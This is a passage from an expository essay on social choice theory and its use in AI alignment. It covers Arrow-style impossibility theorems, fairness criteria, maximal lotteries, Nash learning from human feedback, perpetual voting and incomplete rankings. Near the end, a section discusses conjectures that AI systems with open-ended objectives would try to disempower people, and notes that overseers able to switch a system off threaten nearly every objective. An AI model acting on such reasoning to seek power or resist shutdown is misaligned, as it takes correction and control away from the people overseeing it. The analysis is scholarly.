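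The distortion bounds also assume the comparability between people's utilities that Arrow rejected. Everyone's utilities lie on the same scale from 0 to 1, and everyone has the same $\beta$. If two people have equally strong preferences but one answers carefully and the other clicks carelessly, the model can represent the difference only as a larger gap in utility for the careful person. Nash learning can choose its mix without a common scale, but the claim that the mix produces high average utility still depends on one.

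### Asking how much people care

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers should collect the strength of people's preferences directly. They prove that no method using only comparisons that record which answer people prefer can always find the better model, because people who weigh the questions differently can make the same choices. For example, one model might correct a dangerous medical error while another improves the style of two harmless answers. The second model wins two comparisons to one, though the medical correction matters far more.

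To address this, they ask labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, which reportedly took 6 to 10 percent longer than ordinary comparisons. In a small test where labellers could also judge the whole models, training on stated payments favoured the model they preferred in 90 percent of cases, while training on comparisons did so in 83 percent. On a larger dataset, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often, but the payment method did better by 4 percentage points when cases were weighted by stated payment.

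Whitfill and Slocum treat the preferences as those of a single developer, so they don't claim to solve a problem of social choice. Money is a poor common unit for many people, since a dollar usually means less to someone rich, and the labellers never had to pay. To adjust for differences between labellers, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's figures by their standard deviation. This removes differences in wealth and habit, but also any real difference in how much people care. It also makes the weight of each judgment depend on the other answers that person happened to see, which brings back the problem with scoring everyone from 0 to 1.

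Developers could also learn more from ordinary comparisons. With one comparison per person, they can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing preferences, since both produce even results. If they ask each person twice, indifferent people will often contradict themselves, while people with strong preferences rarely will. Halpern and colleagues review proofs that, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. Developers could then pursue goals other than average utility, such as avoiding answers that some people hate. The time people take to choose may provide further evidence of how strong their preferences are.

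### Causal information and fairness

More data about defendants would make risk scores more accurate, but the fairness criteria would still conflict unless the scores were perfect. Causal information could instead help by changing what the criteria compare.

Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva proposed such a criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A prediction is *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, allowing for everything else that would then have been different. Let $\hat Y$ be the prediction, $G$ the person's group and $X$ the other data about them. The requirement is

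$$P(\hat Y_{G\leftarrow g}=y \mid X=x, G=g) = P(\hat Y_{G\leftarrow g'}=y \mid X=x, G=g),$$

where $\hat Y_{G\leftarrow g'}$ is the prediction the person would have received as a member of group $g'$.

One of their examples is an insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of a driver's car. The arrows in this diagram run from causes to effects:

**race → red car ← aggressive driving → accidents**

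In a hypothetical example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. If an insurer charges more for red cars, some drivers pay more than they would have if their race had been different, even if the insurer ignores race. To be fair in this sense, the insurer has to use race to work out how much of the preference for red reflects aggression.

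This criterion doesn't remove the conflict between the others. Nothing in the diagram causes race, so a score that meets the criterion has the same distribution for every race. The score is then independent of group, which, as shown earlier, is incompatible with calibration when base rates differ.

The philosopher Fabian Beigang tries to reconcile the original criteria in *Reconciling Algorithmic Fairness Criteria* (2023). He argues that a gap in error rates or precision is evidence of unfairness only if group membership is responsible for it. The criteria can't establish this on their own, because the groups may also differ in ways that are causally relevant to the outcome. He therefore recommends matching people in the two groups who are alike in those respects, as researchers do when they estimate the effect of a treatment, and then applying the criteria to the matched people.

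We can try this on the court that flagged everyone with a risk score of 0.6 and nobody with a score of 0.1. Suppose a single causally relevant trait explains the difference between the two scores. Group A has 800 people with the trait and 200 without it, and group B has 200 with it and 800 without it, so we can match 200 people with the trait and 200 without it across the two groups.

| Matched people | Group A | Group B |
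|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 35% | 35% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 31% | 31% |
| False negative rate | 14% | 14% |

The criteria now agree because matching has made the base rates equal, which is one of the exceptions to the theorem. But the court's decisions haven't changed. The comparison leaves out 600 flagged members of group A, 240 of whom would not be arrested again. Matching also requires similar people in both groups. It is impossible in Hedden's example because nobody in one room has the same coin as anybody in the other.

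The main objection is that the choice of a causal model can settle the dispute in advance. Suppose the trait is a previous arrest, and the police arrest members of group A more often for the same conduct. The score passes if we accept previous arrests as a relevant difference, but fails if we match people by their conduct, because members of group A then get higher scores than members of group B who behaved the same way. Green describes the same problem in college admissions, where judging all applicants by their grades treats equally qualified people alike but perpetuates the effects of unequal schools.

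Better data can settle part of this disagreement, such as whether the police treat the groups differently, but not whether a court should hold a record against someone if unequal policing helped produce it. Beigang's method at least requires both sides to say which differences they consider relevant and why.

### Why population ethics gains nothing

Arrhenius's theorems already allow exact comparisons of everyone's welfare, so measuring welfare better would not remove the contradiction between his conditions. Those conditions directly determine how some populations compare. A ranking that used further facts, of any kind, could still avoid the contradiction only by reversing one of these comparisons, which would violate the condition behind it.

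Learning more about what welfare consists of could still matter. For example, it might show that a series of slight losses cannot lead from an excellent life to a mediocre one, which would contradict an assumption of the sixth theorem. But measuring each life's welfare more precisely would not be enough to show this, because the assumption concerns how the welfare levels of different lives are related.

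## Lotteries and taking turns

In Condorcet's cycle, the three voters are in symmetrical positions and so are the three options, so the profile gives no reason to choose A, B or C over the others. A rule that must name one winner therefore has to favour one of the voters arbitrarily. Giving each option a one-third chance treats the voters alike, because each has the same chance of getting her best, middle or worst option. The majority's preferences still form a cycle, but the rule no longer has to choose where to break it.

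### Drawing a ballot from a hat

Lotteries also help discourage false ballots. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) studies rules that turn rankings without ties into a probability for each option. A voter manipulates such a rule by submitting a false ranking that gives her a lottery with higher expected utility than her true ranking would.

The simplest rule that nobody can manipulate is *random dictatorship*, which draws one ballot at random and chooses its first option. A voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then she gets whatever she put first, so she has no reason to lie. Another such rule draws two options at random and uses all the ballots to decide between them by majority, but everyone may consider both options terrible.

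Gibbard proved that every rule nobody can manipulate is a random mixture of rules under which only one voter's ballot counts and rules under which only two fixed options can win. If there are at least three options and the rule must never choose one that everybody ranks below another, it must be a lottery over dictators. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, point out that the only such lottery that treats all voters equally gives every ballot the same chance of being chosen. As their title indicates, not all of its good properties hold when voters may rank options as tied.

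Gibbard did not regard this as an escape, and called all such mixtures "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". One defect is that random dictatorship never selects a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Suppose there are two voters, one who gives A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, and one who gives them 0, 0.9 and 1. Random dictatorship chooses A or C with equal probability, so each voter's expected utility is 0.5, though both would get 0.9 from B. Gibbard proved that if we also exclude lotteries that are worse for everyone than some other lottery, only ordinary dictatorship remains.

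### Maximal lotteries

We can use more of each ballot if we accept some manipulation. Imagine a game in which two players each secretly name an option. The player whose option has majority support against the other's wins as many points as the size of the majority's margin. A *maximal lottery* is a way of choosing at random that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. In symbols, let $M_{xy}$ be the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. The lottery $p$ is maximal if

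$$\sum_{x,y} p_x\,M_{xy}\,q_y \ge 0 \quad\text{for every lottery } q.$$

If one option beats every other by majority, the best strategy is to name it every time. In Condorcet's cycle, the game has the same structure as rock, paper, scissors, so the maximal lottery gives each option a one-third chance.

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives an example of an uneven cycle in which a hundred delegates are choosing a national budget. We leave out the example's fourth proposal because it doesn't affect the result.

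| Delegates | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | A, B, C |
| 20 | B, A, C |
| 45 | C, A, B |
| 10 | B, C, A |

A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of the three proposals. The average winnings are $10c-40b$ against an opponent who names A, $40a-10c$ against B, and $10b-10a$ against C. None of these may be negative, so $4b \le c \le 4a$ and $a \le b$. Together these require $a=b$ and $c=4a$, so A and B each have a probability of 1/6 and C has a probability of 2/3.

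The delegates can mix the budget proposals in the same proportions, so they don't have to gamble. Education gets 40 percent of the money under A, 30 percent under B and 20 percent under C, so it would get 25 percent under the mixture.

C gets the largest share even though A has the biggest victory. A player who expects her opponent to name A will name C, and C becomes safer as A's lead over B grows, because only B beats C. This gives A's supporters a reason to lie. If ten of the 25 delegates who rank the proposals A, B, C pretend to prefer B to A, A's lead over B falls to 20 and the probabilities for A, B and C become 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. By ranking A lower, these delegates have made A, their favourite, more likely to be chosen and C, their least favourite, less likely.

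### An Arrow theorem for lotteries

Brandl and Brandt prove that maximal lotteries come from the only collective preferences that treat everyone equally and meet versions of Arrow's conditions, including unanimity and independence. The result requires at least five options, and the group must compare lotteries as well as the options themselves. The group prefers lottery $p$ to lottery $q$ if, when we draw one option from each and pick a person at random, that person is more likely to prefer the option from $p$ than the one from $q$. There is always a maximal lottery, meaning one that is at least as good as every other under these preferences.

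This result depends on two changes besides the use of chance. First, collective preferences need not be transitive. The majority still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but none of the three is preferred to the maximal lottery. Second, the result restricts how people compare lotteries. They may rank the options in any order, but they must prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better result. A delegate who ranks the proposals A, B, C must prefer a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to the certainty of B, even if she thinks that B is almost as good as A and that C would be a disaster.

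Under this restriction, even one person's preferences can cycle. Suppose someone ranks four options A, B, C, D and considers these lotteries:

1. C for certain
2. A with probability 2/5, otherwise D
3. B with probability 3/5, otherwise D

The first lottery gives a better result than the second 60 percent of the time. The second does better than the third 40 percent of the time and worse 36 percent of the time. The third does better than the first 60 percent of the time. Ranking these lotteries by which is more likely to give the better result therefore produces a cycle. If people and the group instead compare lotteries by expected utility, Arrow's impossibility returns when there are at least four options. So lotteries avoid this impossibility only if we also ignore strength of preference and give up a transitive ranking.

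The independence condition in this theorem applies to preferences, so an option's probability can change when another option is removed. In Condorcet's cycle, each of the three options has a one-third chance of winning. If C becomes unavailable, A beats B by two votes to one and wins for certain, so B's chance falls from a third to zero. Independence still holds because the majority preferred A to B all along.

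### Nash learning from human feedback

Language models already choose their answers partly at random, so a lottery is a natural target for training them. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method that achieved the best worst-case bound on average utility in the work of Gölz and colleagues. The method replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Unlike a list of rewards, a preference model can represent a cycle. The developer then looks for an assistant whose answers people prefer to any competitor's at least half the time. During training, the assistant and an opponent both answer a question, and the assistant learns from the preference model's estimate. In the main version, the opponent is a blend of the current assistant and the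 model it started from.

Munos and colleagues illustrate the advantage with three types of people in nearly equal numbers, whose combined preferences form a cycle. Reward training produces an assistant that always gives the same answer, and a tiny change in the group sizes can make it always give a different one. Under Nash learning, the assistant gives each answer about a third of the time, and the same change barely affects these frequencies.

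Munos and colleagues also trained models to summarise online posts, with another language model, PaLM 2, judging the summaries. The best Nash version beat a model trained on rewards in 60 percent of comparisons. A version that trained only against itself won 49 percent, and one that trained only against the original model won 15 percent. They warn that the comparison with reward training may be unfair, because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality, and they did not intend to show that one method is superior.

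Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved that the target of Nash learning is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two answers choose either with equal probability. They tested this on Gemma 2 2b, a small language model, by asking it for its favourite colour. The training data were 2,048 simulated comparisons from each of three populations.

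| Population | Reward training | Maximal lottery training |
|---|---|---|
| Two prefer red to blue, three prefer blue to red | Blue | Blue |
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red | Blue |
| Three people in a majority cycle | Always green | Each colour about a third of the time |

Adding green to the first population makes reward training switch from blue to red, as expected from a method that follows Borda's rule (red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2). The other method keeps blue. This confirms the theory, but only for one question with three possible answers. Real developers have to estimate preferences between far more answers, from people who disagree about what the question calls for.

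Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe maximal lotteries as the only probabilistic voting system that circumvents Arrow's theorem. That holds under Brandl and Brandt's assumptions, which exclude strength of preference. The second population also shows that maximal lotteries don't generally represent minorities. Three in five people support blue, which a maximal lottery would choose with certainty, whereas random dictatorship would give red a 40 percent chance.

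Training towards an equilibrium also brings technical problems. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple method in which the model trains against itself converges, but finds that it may be unstable. It proposes Nash Prox, which adds a stabilising step, and reports tests of it on language models. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model also makes the final mix depend partly on which answers that model tended to produce. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of an answer don't affect a maximal lottery, but that near-copies can, however similar they are.

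### What lotteries do for the other theorems

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro showed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) how to equalise error rates by choosing between cutoffs at random. In the two-group example, the court's tool gives only two scores, so moving the cutoffs can't equalise the error rates unless the court flags everybody or nobody. Drawing lots between cutoffs makes intermediate rates possible. This is the lottery that raised the court's mistakes from 500 to 825 and flagged 45 percent of the low-risk people in group B but none in group A.

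Randomising does not resolve the conflict between calibration and the two balance conditions. A lottery gives Arrow's problem a new kind of output, but a risk score is already a probability. The proof of the fairness theorem uses only the average scores of people with and without the outcome, so the same two equations apply if the developer randomises the scores, and the only solution is still a perfect score.

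Sen's paradox also survives lotteries. Any lottery over the book must give some chance to at least one of three outcomes: Lewd reads it, Prude reads it, or nobody does. Each outcome draws an objection that the lottery has to override. If Lewd might read it, both men would rather transfer that chance to Prude. If Prude might read it, he would rather transfer the chance to nobody, which is within his rights. If there is a chance that nobody reads it, Lewd would rather transfer that chance to himself, which is within his rights.

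In population ethics, we want to know which population is better, and we can't find that out by holding a lottery between them. Thornley's theorem also applies directly to risky prospects.

### Taking turns

When a group makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, its members can take turns getting the result they prefer. If the voters in Condorcet's cycle choose A on the first day, B on the second and C on the third, each gets her best, middle and worst option once. On any given day, two of the three voters would still prefer a different choice, but after three days nobody has a worse record than anybody else.

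Martin Lackner, a computer scientist, developed this idea in *Perpetual Voting* (2020). Voters approve of as many options as they like in each round, and those who have often lost gain influence. Under one of his rules, a voter who approved of the winning option in $k$ earlier rounds has a weight of $1/(k+1)$, and the option whose supporters have the greatest total weight wins.

Suppose five friends watch a film every week. Three approve only of comedies and two only of horror films, with ties going to comedy.

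| Week | Weight for comedy | Weight for horror | Film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 | Comedy |
| 2 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 2 × 1 = 2 | Horror |
| 3 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | Comedy |
| 4 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | Comedy |
| 5 | 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | Horror |

The horror fans get two films in five, in proportion to their numbers. Majority voting would give them none. Random dictatorship would give them two on average, but they would have an 8 percent chance of five comedies in a row.

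The rule's choices now depend on past results as well as on what people want now. It also counts every round equally, so if the friends use it to choose a film one week and a flat the next, someone who won the film has less say about the flat. Voters can also exploit the use of past results. If one comedy fan pretends in the first week to like neither film, comedy still wins on the tie. Her weight stays at 1, so the second week is also a tie and comedy wins again. In this case the horror fans catch up by the fifth week, but they might not if the group broke up sooner.

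Taking turns between criteria doesn't help the court in the same way. If it used calibrated scores one week and equalised error rates the next, it would violate one of the two criteria every week, and a defendant judged only once would gain nothing from the procedure used in the other week.

### Fair chances and fair results

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond gave the best-known argument for valuing chances. Suppose Ruth and Sam have equally strong claims to one dose of a medicine.

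| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ruth | Ruth gets it | Ruth gets it |
| Toss a coin | Ruth gets it | Sam gets it |

Either way one person is cured, so expected total welfare is the same. Diamond thought the coin toss better because it gives Sam a fair chance. He was objecting to John Harsanyi's argument that a society should rank risky policies by expected utility, as rational individuals do. If giving Ruth the medicine is as good as giving it to Sam, expected utility theory implies that tossing the coin is no better than simply choosing one of them.

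Harsanyi rejected Diamond's conclusion. The argument for his side is that if the coin lands heads, Ruth has the medicine and Sam has nothing, just as if we had simply given it to her. Someone who prefers a toss to giving Ruth the medicine therefore seems to have a reason to toss again, and again. The economist Mark Machina replied in 1989 that a chance someone has already had still counts, so Sam can't demand a second toss after being treated fairly in the first. John Broome suggested including the fairness of the treatment in the description of the outcome. "Ruth gets it after a fair toss" is then better than "Ruth gets it through favouritism", and we can value the toss without giving up expected utility.

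Broome's reply removes the inconsistency, but Sam is still ill. A fair chance is a poor substitute for a share of a benefit, and is the best we can offer only when we can't divide or repeat the benefit.

For an AI system that makes millions of decisions, it matters whether the lottery is held for every answer or only once. If an assistant draws afresh for every answer, a user who asks 3,000 questions on which opinion is evenly split three ways will get each kind of answer about 1,000 times, so the lottery works much like taking turns. Halpern and colleagues note that sampling from a mixture of models in this way preserves diversity over repeated use. If the draw happens once, during training, everyone gets the same result. The colour model that always answered green was in effect the product of such a lottery, since small accidents of training decided between three equally supported colours.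 People who preferred red or blue may have had a fair chance before training, but they lost every time afterwards.

A court or hospital using such a system may make a million decisions, but most people affected face only one or two. If it flags 45 percent of low-risk people by lottery, it can accurately predict how many it will flag, but each person flagged suffers the full harm of a mistake.

If one rater in 100,000 wants the assistant to give dangerous instructions, random dictatorship would also produce them about ten times in a million answers. And a false belief held by a tenth of the raters should not determine a tenth of the answers to a factual question. Maximal lotteries avoid both problems when a majority prefers the better answer to every alternative. But if the same 60 percent outvote the same 40 percent on every question, the minority loses all one million decisions, and only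 a rule that tracks past results would give them a turn.

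## Leaving some options unranked

A lottery can settle what to do when the options form a cycle, but the cycle remains. We can remove it by leaving some pairs unranked. Suppose we keep only the majority's preference for A over B from Condorcet's example and don't rank C against either. The resulting ranking is transitive but not complete.

### When neither option is better

The philosopher Joseph Raz described someone who must choose between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other, but this doesn't mean they are equally good. If they were, a small rise in the lawyer's salary would make the legal career better, yet to many people it still doesn't seem better. Ruth Chang named this the *small-improvement argument*.

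The test counts against indifference, but it leaves several other explanations:

- *Ignorance*: one career is better, or they are equal, but we don't know which.
- *Incomparability*: no positive relation holds between them, so neither is better and they are not equal.
- *Parity*: they stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls being "on a par".
- *Vagueness*: it is indeterminate which career is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether someone is bald.

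Chang (2013) warns in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* against concluding that two options are incomparable just because no common unit measures both. For example, we can rank a brilliant legal career above a dismal musical one without such a unit.

Chang's argument for parity compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. It uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable to him. Chang thinks such a small difference can't make comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable to everyone in the series, including Michelangelo. This resembles the old argument that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable" in the same way. *Parity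 and Comparability* suggests that the premise about small differences may assume what Chang is trying to prove.

An incomplete ranking leaves two options unranked whether they are incomparable or on a par. The difference matters later, when we ask whether a choice between them can be justified.

### Rankings that require agreement

The *strong Pareto rule* ranks one option at least as high as another only if everyone does. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, apply it to three people:

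| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y, Z |
| 2 | Y, X, Z |
| 3 | X, Z, Y |

Everyone prefers X to Z, so X is above Z. The other two pairs are unranked. The rule handles every profile, satisfies unanimity and independence, gives transitive results, and has no dictator. But a single person can prevent society from ranking two options. If ten people each had an even chance of preferring either of two options, independently of the others, the chance that they would all agree would be only 1 in 512.

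Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, proved that every rule that keeps Arrow's other conditions but allows unranked pairs has an *oligarchy*, a group that decides any question on which its members agree. If two members have opposite preferences about a pair, the pair is unranked. If the rule treats everyone equally, the oligarchy is the whole society.

The proof starts like the proof of Arrow's theorem, whose first stage doesn't need a complete ranking. Let G be the smallest decisive group. Suppose some members of G prefer x to y, the others don't, and the collective ranking nevertheless puts y at least as high as x. We add a third option, w:

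| People | Position of w |
|---|---|
| Members of G who prefer x to y | Between x and y |
| Other members of G | Below both |
| Everyone outside G | Above both |

Everyone in G prefers x to w, so x ranks above w. If y ranked at least as high as x, then by transitivity y would also rank above w. But the second set of people prefers y to w and everyone else prefers w to y, so the second set would be almost decisive, and therefore decisive, despite being smaller than G. This contradicts our choice of G, so y can't rank as high as x. A preference held by any member of G therefore blocks the opposite ranking.

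We could instead rank every pair and require only strict preferences to be transitive. A rule could then tie X with Y and Y with Z in the example while ranking X above Z. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, written more than forty years before it was published, Gibbard (2014) proved that this also leads to an oligarchy, except that disagreement among its members produces a tie. He called it a "liberum veto" oligarchy, after the rule that let any member of the old Polish parliament block its decisions. A small oligarchy is undemocratic, and he thought a large one would be "paralyzed by the slightest controversy", as Duddy and Piggins quote him.

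### Weaker vetoes

Duddy and Piggins propose using degrees of truth instead of leaving pairs unranked. If two thirds of people prefer X to Y, then "society prefers X to Y" is true to degree 2/3. One objector can stop the degree from reaching 1 but can't reduce it to 0. They prove that vetoes can stay this weak only under some ways of extending transitivity to degrees.

We still need to know what degree is high enough to act on. If anything above one half is enough, majority cycles return. A higher threshold can prevent them, at least when no voter ranks options as tied. In a cycle of $n$ steps, each voter must reject at least one step, because her own ranking contains no cycle. So on average the steps have the support of at most $(n-1)/n$ of the voters, and they can't all have more than that. With three options, requiring the support of more than two thirds of voters is enough to prevent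 cycles. With ten, the requirement rises to more than 90 percent, which Holliday and Kelley (2021), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, consider too high for many elections.

They also recommend weakening independence. Their approach first measures one option's advantage over another, for instance by the margin of votes, using only people's preferences about that pair. To rank higher, the option must have an advantage that exceeds a standard, which can depend on the rest of the profile. Two votes to one might be enough to rank A above B when nothing else conflicts with that ranking, but not when the same votes are part of Condorcet's cycle.

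The *Split Cycle* rule fits this approach. It discards the narrowest victories in every majority cycle. Among the hundred budget delegates in the previous section, A beat B by 40 votes, B beat C by 10 and C beat A by 10. Only A's victory over B survives, so A and C are both unbeaten. If every delegate moved B to the bottom, there would be no cycle and C would rank above A, although nobody had changed their preference between A and C. Split Cycle therefore violates independence, but it gives no delegate a veto.

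Leaving pairs of options unranked doesn't help with Sen's paradox. Prude's right, Lewd's right and their shared preference each exclude an option by requiring another to rank above it, so leaving any of those pairs unranked would mean ignoring a right or a unanimous preference. The fairness theorem doesn't involve ranking options.

### A neutral range for new lives

In population ethics, leaving some populations unranked lets us avoid choosing a single critical level. On a *critical-range view*, we calculate each population's value at every critical level in some range, and rank one population above another only if its value is higher at all of them. John Broome, in *Weighing Lives* (2004), defends a related view that there is a single neutral level but its location is vague.

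Suppose the range of critical levels runs from 0 to 5, and we add one person at 4 to a population of ten people at 100. Adding her makes things better if the critical level is 0 and worse if it is 5, so the two populations are unranked. They aren't equally good, because then adding her at 4.5, which is better than adding her at 4, would also be better than not adding her. But the population with her at 4.5 is still unranked against the original ten.

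| Change | Effect at level 0 | Effect at level 5 | Compared with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one person at 6 | +6 | +1 | Better |
| Add one person at 4 | +4 | −1 | Unranked |
| Add one person at −1 | −1 | −6 | Worse |
| Add one person at 4 and lower one of the ten by 2 | +2 | −3 | Unranked |
| Add 100 people at 4 and lower all of the ten from 100 to 61 | +10 | −490 | Unranked |

The last two rows illustrate Broome's objection that neutrality of this kind is "greedy". Adding a person at 4 was supposed to be ethically neutral, so if somebody else also suffers a loss, the overall change should be bad. Instead, it is neither better nor worse than making no change. The same can happen with gains. Adding 100 people at 1 and raising each of the original ten by 39 is also neither better nor worse than making no change.

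The problem grows with the number of people added, because each new person widens the gap between the effects at the two ends of the range by 5. A policy that leads to a million extra births could impose large losses on people who already exist and still not rank below the alternative. Treating the neutral level as vague gives the same arithmetic, but makes it indeterminate whether the policy makes things worse, which is little help to somebody deciding whether to adopt it.

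The range view also softens, without removing, the conflict in Arrhenius's four-population cycle. We can compare the populations in the order used in that proof:

| Comparison | At level 0 | At level 5 | Range view |
|---|---|---|---|
| C against B | C better | C better | C better |
| B against A-plus | B better | B better | B better |
| A-plus against A | A-plus better | A better | Unranked |
| A against C | C better | A better | Unranked |

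On this view, A-plus is not worse than A, which is all Dominance Addition requires. But Quality requires A to be at least as good as C, and the view leaves A and C unranked. It therefore violates Quality, though less severely than the total view, which ranks C above A.

### Eckersley's uncertainty theorems

Eckersley thinks AI systems that make high-stakes decisions should have objectives with gaps or uncertainty of this kind. He rejects four other responses to the impossibility theorems. First, he argues that medical and bureaucratic tools already make trade-offs between the same values, so present systems' decisions aren't too small for the theorems to matter. Second, learning from human choices doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking, because any such ranking must violate one of the conditions. Third, a formula that combines the competing theories needs an exchange rate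 between them, and a rate between average and total welfare that suits today's population could leave the average with almost no influence in a much larger one. Finally, he considers it irresponsible to build in one of the unwelcome conclusions while people disagree so much about which to accept.

His first theorem is about incomplete rankings. Suppose a set of conditions requires a cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next. We can't accept all the other comparisons and leave only the last one open. If the first option is at least as good as the second, the second as the third, and so on to the end, then by transitivity the first is at least as good as the last. This ranks the remaining pair in the opposite direction to the one its condition requires. To avoid this, we have to leave at least two comparisons open, as the critical-range view does.

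Eckersley calls an open comparison "uncertain satisfaction" of the condition behind it. This is generous, because a ranking that never compares A and C doesn't satisfy a condition that requires A to be at least as good as C. Arrhenius's theorem doesn't assume completeness, so leaving pairs open avoids the impossibility only if we also weaken Quality to require only that A is not worse than C.

His second theorem replaces gaps with probabilities. Imagine that one of several complete orderings is correct, but we don't know which. For a cycle of $n$ steps, let $v_i$ be the probability that the correct ordering violates step $i$. Every ordering must violate at least one step, so

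$$v_1+v_2+\cdots+v_n \ge 1.$$

At least one condition has a probability of $1/n$ or more of being violated, because if every $v_i$ were less than $1/n$, the sum would be less than 1. Eckersley reaches the same bound by a longer calculation. For the four-step population cycle, this bound is one quarter. The argument behind the supermajority thresholds is the same, with shares of voters in place of probabilities. In Condorcet's cycle, each of the three voters rejects a different step, so one third of the voters reject each step.

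We should base our probabilities on the arguments for each view rather than aim for this minimum, even if that makes one condition much more likely to fail than the others. As we saw earlier, for each of the four conditions there is a ranking that violates only that one. We could reach the minimum exactly by giving each of those four rankings a probability of 25 percent, but one of them treats all populations as equally good, and nobody should be 25 percent confident of that.

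The bound also becomes weaker as the cycle gets longer. If a proof uses 1,000 small steps, each could have only a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, so we could be almost certain of each step and still know that at least one is false.

### Arrow and incentives

Eckersley is more optimistic about Arrow's theorem. He attributes it to two constraints that may not apply to AI systems, the incomparability of people's preferences and the need for *incentive compatibility*, meaning that people must have no reason to misreport their preferences. He is right about the first, since comparing welfare between people does offer a way around the theorem. The second matters for the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem but is not one of Arrow's conditions, and Arrow's theorem holds even when everyone is honest.

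### Two conjectures about power

Eckersley also connects certainty about objectives with *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals may adopt the same intermediate goals, such as stopping people from interfering. His *totalitarian convergence conjecture* is that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others. His *pluralistic non-convergence conjecture* is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

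He doesn't prove either conjecture, but supports both by comparison with politics, where totalitarian movements have often been sure they knew what was best. The first conjecture is plausible as a warning, because other people are likely to get in the way of any very specific goal. He allows exceptions for objectives carefully designed to respect other agents, but isn't sure this is possible.

The second is harder to accept. Suppose a system is unsure whether to maximise total or average welfare. More computers and money would help with either, so its uncertainty gives it no reason to seek less power. The exception may also cover the most important case, because people who can switch the system off threaten nearly every objective it might have.

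A system that is uncertain about its objective can assign a number to each outcome under every candidate objective and maximise the probability-weighted average, but that average is itself a complete and certain objective. The system has a better reason to leave people in control if it expects to learn from them which objective is right. This reason would weaken as it became more confident and expected to learn less.

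### Choosing without a best option

An incomplete ranking may contain no option that is at least as good as all the others. Sen distinguished between *optimisation*, which requires such an option, and *maximisation*, which requires only one that no other option beats. Weymark points out that a finite set of options with a transitive ranking always contains an unbeaten one. If it didn't, we could keep moving to a better option until we returned to an earlier one, which transitivity rules out.

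Maximisation therefore always gives an answer, but it may permit too much. In the four-population example, A (the thousand people at 100) and C (the enormous population at 3) are both unbeaten, so we may choose C over A. Someone who adopted a critical range to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion might not be satisfied with a view on which C isn't better than A but we may still create it.

Chang rejects maximisation as a general account of justified choice. On her view, a positive relation between the options justifies a choice, and "not worse" isn't a positive relation. We may be justified in choosing either of the two careers if they are on a par, but neither choice can be rationally justified if they are incomparable.

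Maximisation also faces a money-pump objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains using careers. Suppose a lawyer switches to a career in music, which is not worse than her law job. She then gets an offer of a slightly worse law job, which isn't worse than music either, so she accepts. Each switch was permissible, but she has ended up worse off than she began. If she pays to get her original job back, she can repeat the cycle.

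With intransitive preferences, every exchange was an improvement by the person's own standards. Here she could have refused at any point, so the objection shows only that maximisation permits a bad sequence. Broome replies that by choosing music over the original legal career, she also chose it over anything worse than that career. She can still change her mind, but then she has to disown her earlier choice. Nien-hê Hsieh argues that someone who constantly switches careers misunderstands what makes a career worth choosing, because success in a career requires commitment. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, we can create a new reason to stay with one by committing to it.

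An AI system could follow Broome's advice by keeping a record of the options it has rejected and never accepting one that is worse than any of them. Without a record, drawing lots between unranked options can still lead to a worse outcome. If the lawyer's two switches each depend on a coin toss, she has a one in four chance of ending up in the worse legal job. A drawback of keeping a record is that two systems facing identical options may have to act differently because they rejected different options earlier.

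Risk causes another difficulty, which Caspar Hare described in 2010. Suppose two agencies will use the same coin toss to assign someone a career:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First agency | Law and a small bonus | Music and a small bonus |
| Second agency | Music | Law |

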